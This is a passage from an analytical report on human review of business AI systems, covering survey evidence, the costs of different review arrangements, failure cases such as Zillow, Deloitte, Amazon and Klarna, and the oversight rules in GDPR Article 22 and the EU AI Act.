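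Interviewees did cite gaps in skills. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* reports that the problem the AI should solve is often poorly understood or poorly explained. Leaders lack technical knowledge and data scientists lack knowledge of the business, so the model ends up slightly off target and useless. For example, a retailer might ask for a model that predicts which customers will leave, when it needs to know which ones a discount would persuade to stay. Other causes included inadequate data, too little investment in infrastructure, and technology that was not ready. RAND treats the availability of talent, along with computing power, as a special case.

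In Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, Stanford engineering professor Arvind Karunakaran traces the problems of in-house projects to early interactions between developers and other employees. Both sources support involving people who know the business when a company decides what to build. The retailer's model addresses the wrong question, and having a reviewer approve its outputs every day would not change that.

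Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that RAND's interviewees may have been inclined to blame their bosses, since most were engineers without management jobs. Later retellings also make the finding sound more exact than it is. Dataconomy, for example, attributes to RAND the claim that 84% of AI failures are "leadership-driven, not technical". Interviews can show at most what share of the interviewees blamed leadership. To establish what share of failures leadership caused, RAND would have needed a representative sample of failed projects and a cause for each one.

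The other 80% figure is the common claim that data preparation takes up 80% of the time on an AI project. TechSpot quotes one of RAND's interviewees as saying that "80 percent of AI is the dirty work of data engineering." This is an experienced person's impression, and timesheets might show a different number. Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. If 80% of data scientists name preparation as their most time-consuming task, it might still take up only 40% of their week.

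Even an accurate figure for the share of project time spent on data preparation would be a poor measure of how much AI needs people. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of preparation and 20 hours of modelling. If new software cuts the modelling to five hours, preparation rises from 80% of the time to 94%, although it still takes 80 hours. Software can also do some of the preparation. The accountants in Choi and Xie's study spent less time on data entry once they had generative AI. A better argument for involving people at this stage is that someone has to know that a recorded zero can mean a closed shop, as in the cold remedy example.

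### Where the 95% comes from

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA initiative at the MIT Media Lab, became famous in August 2025 for the statement that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), the statement alarmed investors but was not quite what the research found. The report drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and a review of over 300 public AI projects. Estrada (2025), also in Fortune, gave the number of interviews as 150.

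| Share of organisations that | General-purpose language models | Tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95% comes from the last column and includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded, so 75% of pilots failed, though some of these may still have been running. For general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, four in five pilots led to successful use. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations in the interviews, 5% is two or three organisations.

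The report defines success in two ways. The text beside the chart counts a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot, which they admit may be too soon. According to the summary, 95% of organisations are getting "zero return", but a company that never measured its return could have had a good one.

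Challapally and colleagues blame tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to the way a company works, and say that talent is not the core barrier. NANDA has an interest in this diagnosis because it develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommends agents with memory and names NANDA among the frameworks that will help. Two of the report's other findings do give people a role. Interviewees rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most frequent obstacle, and the successful companies let line managers choose projects rather than a central AI team.

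The report also found that tools developed with outside partners reached full use about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. This could mean in-house skill matters less than people think. But the researchers warn that companies that choose partners may differ in other ways, such as being better at buying software.

### How often people check

These studies contain little information about how much checking companies do. The consultancy McKinsey asked about this in a survey published in March 2025. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees review all of its content before use, according to IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*. A similar share, 30% according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), said that employees check 20% or less. Respondents in business, legal and other professional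 services were much more likely than others to report that employees check everything.

Human review is far from universal, even by companies' own accounts. The survey question gave a chatbot's reply to a customer and an image for an advertisement as examples, and the answers may be different for forecasts or credit scores. Executives may also believe that staff review everything when staff approve most of it unread. The managers who reviewed budgets in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues had little idea how many errors they had missed, and their bosses would presumably know even less.

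### What high performers have in common

Later that year, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) compared 109 "high performers" with 1,644 other respondents. High performers were respondents who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and described its value as "significant". Of these, 65% said their organisation had a defined process for deciding how and when a person must validate the AI's output, against 23% of the others. This was one of the practices that best distinguished the two groups.

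The gap is too large to be chance, and it is the most direct survey evidence in favour of human involvement. But the question was whether a company had a rule for human validation, and a company whose rule sends one output in a hundred to a person could truthfully say yes. The result is therefore at least as consistent with choosing which cases to review as with reviewing more of them.

Most respondents with a rule were still not high performers. Based on the percentages, about 450 respondents had a rule, and 71 of them, or 16%, were high performers, compared with 3% of respondents without one.

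Every management practice that McKinsey tested correlated positively with value from AI. High performers were more likely to have committed senior leaders (48% strongly agreed that they did, against 16% of the rest) and to have redesigned their workflows (55% against 20%). A common cause is a likely explanation, since some companies are better run and some respondents are more enthusiastic. McKinsey used a statistical method that estimates the relative contribution of 31 overlapping factors, but it can't remove the influence of factors the survey didn't measure. Each respondent also reported both the company's practices and an estimate of AI's share of profit, which few accounting systems record.

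*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) again lists rules for human involvement among the practices more common at high performers, who still made up about 6% of respondents. High performers were also more than three times as likely as others to be expanding their use of AI agents in most business functions. The companies that say they gain most from AI thus seem to automate more while deciding more carefully where people should step in.

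In 2026, 37% of respondents reported that AI had added anything to operating profit, about the same as the year before, while 80% said it had made them personally more productive. Both figures come from similar respondents answering the same questionnaire, so AI can look like a disappointment or a great success depending on the measure.

Other surveys have similar weaknesses. BCG's *From GenAI Ambition to Enterprise Value*, which covers more than 500 companies, defines its leading group as companies that have captured at least 75% of the value they expected and have at least five AI applications in use. It finds that this group realises over 2.5 times as much value as its peers, but some gap was inevitable because BCG picked the group partly for the value it had captured. A university's involvement does not remove such weaknesses by itself, since Cambridge Service Alliance and HCLTech's *Designing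 GenAI Deployments for Success* (2026) also relies on a survey and interviews with executives, and HCLTech sells technology services.

### From correlation to cause

A better survey would ask what share of outputs a person reviews and how many they change, and would take profit figures from audited accounts. A national statistics office could do this by linking its own survey to the accounts that companies file. That would remove the effect of managers' optimism, but good management might still explain both careful checking and higher profits.

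Following the same companies over time would help with this. McKinsey already has some of the data, because 552 people answered both the 2025 and the 2026 survey. Tinkoff and colleagues used their answers to confirm that the two years were comparable. They could also check whether respondents whose companies introduced a validation rule between the surveys became more likely to report profits from AI. But if 6% of the 552 are high performers, that is only about 33 people. A new chief executive could also introduce the rule and many other improvements in the same year, which would make their effects hard to separate.

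Random assignment would deal with that. A consultancy could offer all its clients help with a validation rule and draw lots to decide which half gets it a year early. But company profits vary for many reasons, which would make the effect hard to detect. If profit margins have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and better review raises them by 1 point, researchers would need about 1,570 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Adjusting for each company's earlier margins would reduce that number, but probably not enough for a consultancy to arrange the trial easily.

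Several of the field experiments randomised within one company, which is much easier than randomising across companies. Such experiments can show whether human checking is worthwhile, but not whether hiring better analysts is, because good analysts affect every decision, including what to build.

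## How companies divide the work, and cases of failure

A company that wants people to oversee an AI system must decide how many outputs people review and whether the system waits for their review. Four arrangements are common, and their costs differ widely.

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves every output. The lender in Zhejiang works this way, with a loan officer who meets each applicant for about half an hour before deciding. Every customer has to wait, and twice as many applications need twice as many officers, but a named person is accountable for each decision. This is practical for large, infrequent decisions, but a forecast for one product in one shop may not be worth the time it takes to read.

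Amazon says staff step in only by exception at its Just Walk Out checkouts. The system uses cameras and shelf sensors to identify what each shopper took, and staff review the recordings when its confidence is low. Only those shoppers wait longer for a receipt. Reviewers are responsible for the cases they see, but whoever wrote the rule for selecting those cases should be responsible for the rest.

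People can also audit a sample of decisions after they have taken effect. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from American lenders, supplies software that recommends whether a loan qualifies. Fannie Mae also requires lenders to recheck a random sample of their loans, typically 10%. These checks happen after closing, so they don't delay borrowers. If a loan breaks the rules, Fannie Mae can make the lender buy it back, even if the lender didn't recheck it.

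Finally, people can set goals and limits and leave each decision to the system, as Zalando's staff do when they choose how much weight a sales campaign gives to immediate revenue. This lets a few people manage hundreds of thousands of prices without delaying decisions. They are responsible for the goal, and a badly chosen goal affects every price at once.

### What each arrangement costs

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a day and checking one takes two minutes. Approving every output would take about 333 hours of work a day, while checking a 5% sample would take about 17.

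The table adds invented but plausible figures. Reviewers cost $40 an hour and work eight hours a day. The system sends them 10% of outputs as exceptions, which take six minutes each because they are harder. One output in 100 is wrong, and 60 of the 100 daily errors are among the exceptions. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors they see, about the same share as the managers who reviewed budgets caught in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues. Setting goals and limits takes an hour a day.

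| Arrangement | Hours a day | Full-time staff | Cost a day | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every output | 333 | 42 | $13,333 | 40 | $333 |
| Review exceptions | 100 | 12.5 | $4,000 | 24 | $167 |
| Audit a 5% sample | 17 | 2 | $667 | 2 | $333 |
| Set goals and limits | 1 | 0.1 | $40 | 0 | n/a |

Reviewing exceptions is the cheapest way to catch an error here, but only because the rule for choosing them finds errors better than chance. If it did no better than chance, the exceptions would contain 10 errors and reviewers would catch four, at a cost of $1,000 per error caught.

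Approving every output also creates a backlog as soon as the company is short of reviewers. Each reviewer can check 240 outputs a day, so if two of the 42 are ill, about 400 outputs are still waiting that evening. Reviewers under pressure may look for shortcuts. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026), an opinion piece, cites a news report that several contractors hired to grade AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

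### What a 5% sample can catch

An audit costs as much per error caught as full review, because the reviewers see the same mix of outputs at the same speed. It is mainly useful for measuring how often the system is wrong. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 3%, the daily sample would contain an average of 15 errors instead of 5, and reviewers would find about 6 instead of 2. Within a few days, the company would have good reason to look for a cause.

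Rare faults are much harder to find. If a fault affects k outputs, the chance that a 5% sample misses all of them is about 0.95<sup>k</sup>, so it takes about 60 faulty outputs for a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one. If reviewers recognise only 40% of the errors they see, it takes about 150 for a 95% chance that they catch one, so a fault that occurs once a day could go unnoticed for five months.

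The audit can't prevent harm, because reviewers check the sampled outputs only after they have taken effect. It also won't reveal an error that the reviewers share with the system, such as a wrong definition of margin. It works best for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as how to label a complaint.

### Zillow's home buying

In November 2021, the American property website Zillow announced that it would close its business of buying and reselling homes. Michigan Public (2021), a radio station, reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of that year and sold only 3,032, and that it planned to cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for. The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter.

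Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. The case has since become a popular example of an algorithm that needed more human judgment, but investors who sued the company blame changes it made to its pricing. A federal court summarised their allegations in its *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). Zillow originally based its offers on an algorithm and input from specialised pricing analysts. It wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month but was falling behind its competitors, so it launched "Project Ketchup", which added systematic "overlays" to its pricing. The investors say that Zillow had decided its model's prices were too low to meet its targets, that the overlays made it overpay, and that employees repeatedly raised concerns.

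The court has not ruled on whether this is true. According to *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action*, a summary by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, the court held that Zillow's statements about its algorithms were potentially misleading because the company was allegedly applying overlays based on human decisions. Hagens Berman (2024), a firm representing the investors, reported that the judge paused the case in November 2024 during an appeal. Zillow's results don't show how much of the loss came from overlays and how much from a model that misjudged the market.

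Having more people adjust prices would not obviously have helped. If the investors are right, people raised the model's prices to meet a volume target. Zillow was buying more than three homes for every one it sold, partly because it couldn't resell them fast enough. A rule that stopped purchases once the company held a certain number of unsold homes would probably have been more useful, because it would have capped the loss whether the model or the managers were to blame.

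### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

More checking would have helped at Deloitte. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the consultancy would refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to Australia's employment department on automated penalties in the welfare system. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system from Azure OpenAI.

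Formally, this was the most cautious arrangement, since Deloitte's consultants were responsible for every page before the client saw it. But Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who knew the field, spotted the errors after the department had published the report. One clue was a book, supposedly by a colleague, that Rudge had never heard of.

The original report listed about 140 references. Checking each one for five minutes would have taken about 12 hours and, at A$300 an hour, cost about A$3,500, less than 1% of the fee. Software could have done most of this work by searching library catalogues and court databases, leaving a person to look into the few references it couldn't find. The department said the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations, but a reader who finds invented sources has little reason to trust the rest.

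### Amazon's checkout

Having people handle just the exceptions saves money only if exceptions are rare. In April 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon's checkout system relied on about 1,000 people in India, and that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with an internal target of 50. If both figures are right, Amazon needed about 14 times as much review as it had planned.

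Amazon called this account inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled video to train the system and checked only a small minority of shopping trips. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Amazon has not published how many trips people reviewed.

That month Amazon also said it would replace the system in its large American supermarkets with carts that scan items. It said customers wanted to see their receipt and savings as they shopped. Amazon kept the system in smaller shops and continued to sell it to other retailers.

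This record contains no evidence that more human involvement would have saved the supermarket system. Reviewers could produce a correct receipt, but according to The Information, they were already doing much of the work the system was supposed to do. A company that uses this arrangement should decide in advance how many exceptions it can afford to have people review, and treat a number well above that as a sign that the system isn't ready.

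### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer service chats, and the company estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, and that their problems took less than two minutes to resolve, compared with 11 before.

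In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, though many press reports called the hiring a reversal. That November, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. The company had changed its rule for exceptions, so customers who wanted a person could get one more easily.

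Siemiatkowski's admission is some evidence that Klarna had too few people, but the company's figures can't show how many it needed. An average satisfaction score can hide poor service for a minority. Suppose 80% of customers are satisfied before the change. Afterwards, satisfaction rises to 82% for the nine in ten with simple questions and falls to 62% for the one in ten with a complicated dispute. The average is still 80%. To find out whether people help, Klarna could send a random sample of complicated disputes straight to a human agent and compare the results with those for the rest.

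Other companies may follow Klarna. McClune cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of employees replaced by AI will be rehired by 2029. McClune also writes that some senior staff already return as contractors at higher rates to supervise the software that replaced them, but gives no numbers on how often this happens.

### When European law requires a person

The law can require a company to involve people even where they don't improve accuracy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, according to Clarip's *GDPR Article 22 (Full Text)*. The regulation's *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

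The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that meets these conditions can therefore let software decide every application, as long as a person is available to those who object.

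A company may not be able to avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the German credit agency SCHUFA. In its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court explained that a credit score is itself an automated decision if banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit. A bank whose officers nearly always follow the score therefore can't safely assume that their presence takes the decision outside Article 22.

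EU lawmakers are revising the GDPR. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April working paper from the Council of the EU, describes a compromise text that keeps the prohibition but clarifies that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October, but the changes are not yet law. Earlier in October, Rijo (2026) wrote in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the proposal had still to reach final negotiations with the European Parliament.

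*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The required oversight depends on the risk and the context, so the article does not generally require a person to approve every output. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

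Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to cover systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. A private company's system already in use by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14, although Article 22 would still apply.

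Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the list is exhaustive, and the entries that matter most in finance are recruitment, decisions about employees, credit scoring of individuals, and life and health insurance. The entry on credit excludes the detection of financial fraud, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm William Fry, in *High risk AI in financial services*, reads the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) as leaving out systems used only for managing insurance claims or designing products.

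| Use of analytics | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's loan application | Yes, if the score largely decides | Yes |
| Rejecting job applicants automatically | Yes | Yes |
| Pricing a person's life or health insurance | Depends on the effect on the person | Yes |
| Pricing a person's car insurance | Depends on the effect on the person | No |
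| Detecting payment fraud | Depends on the effect on the person | No |
| Scoring a company for trade credit | No | No |
| Forecasting demand and ordering stock | No | No |

Most of the systems in the retail experiments are therefore outside both rules. Neither article normally requires a fashion retailer to involve a person in discounting a jacket or restocking a shop.

### Protection or false assurance

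One argument for legal oversight rests on human dignity rather than accuracy. The lawyer's guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* links the article to dignity and describes it as protecting people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". Someone refused a mortgage may reasonably want a person to listen to them, even if the answer stays the same.

The right to contest a decision can also correct errors, and it takes a modest amount of staff time. Suppose a lender refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants a day and 2% of those refused object. Reviewing these 60 cases for half an hour each takes 30 hours, less than a tenth of the time needed to check all 10,000 outputs for two minutes each. The applicants also supply information that the lender's data don't yet show, such as a new job. But nobody objects to a loan they should not have received, and many people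 who were wrongly refused will never complain.

Accountability is a weaker reason to have a person check each decision, because a company can be liable for decisions that no one checked. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, even though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer. But accountability does require that someone at the company has the authority to correct mistakes.

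Critics say that legally required human oversight can make a system look safer than it is. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises researcher Ben Green's argument that evidence does not support such policies, and that restricting only "solely" automated decisions gives superficial protection. It also cites Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame when it fails. A reviewer with two minutes per loan and a manager who dislikes delays is in that position. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people think they can stop worrying about AI once a human looks it over.

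The experiments on error detection support much of this criticism, since both physicians and managers missed many errors. Article 14 does mention automation bias, but reviewers who are aware of the bias may still be affected by it, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight also depends on the people around the reviewer, including colleagues, the system's developers and those affected by its decisions. An AI system that seems certain may discourage a reviewer from asking a colleague for a second opinion. The essay is theoretical, but it fits the Zillow investors' account, in which employees saw a problem but had no power to stop it.

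The criticism applies most to routine approval, where a company can meet a requirement on paper by using a reviewer who never changes a decision. It applies less to a right to contest decisions, because the person who objects has a reason to look for the mistake. Regulators could make either safeguard harder to fake by asking companies how many planted errors their reviewers caught and how often objections changed decisions.
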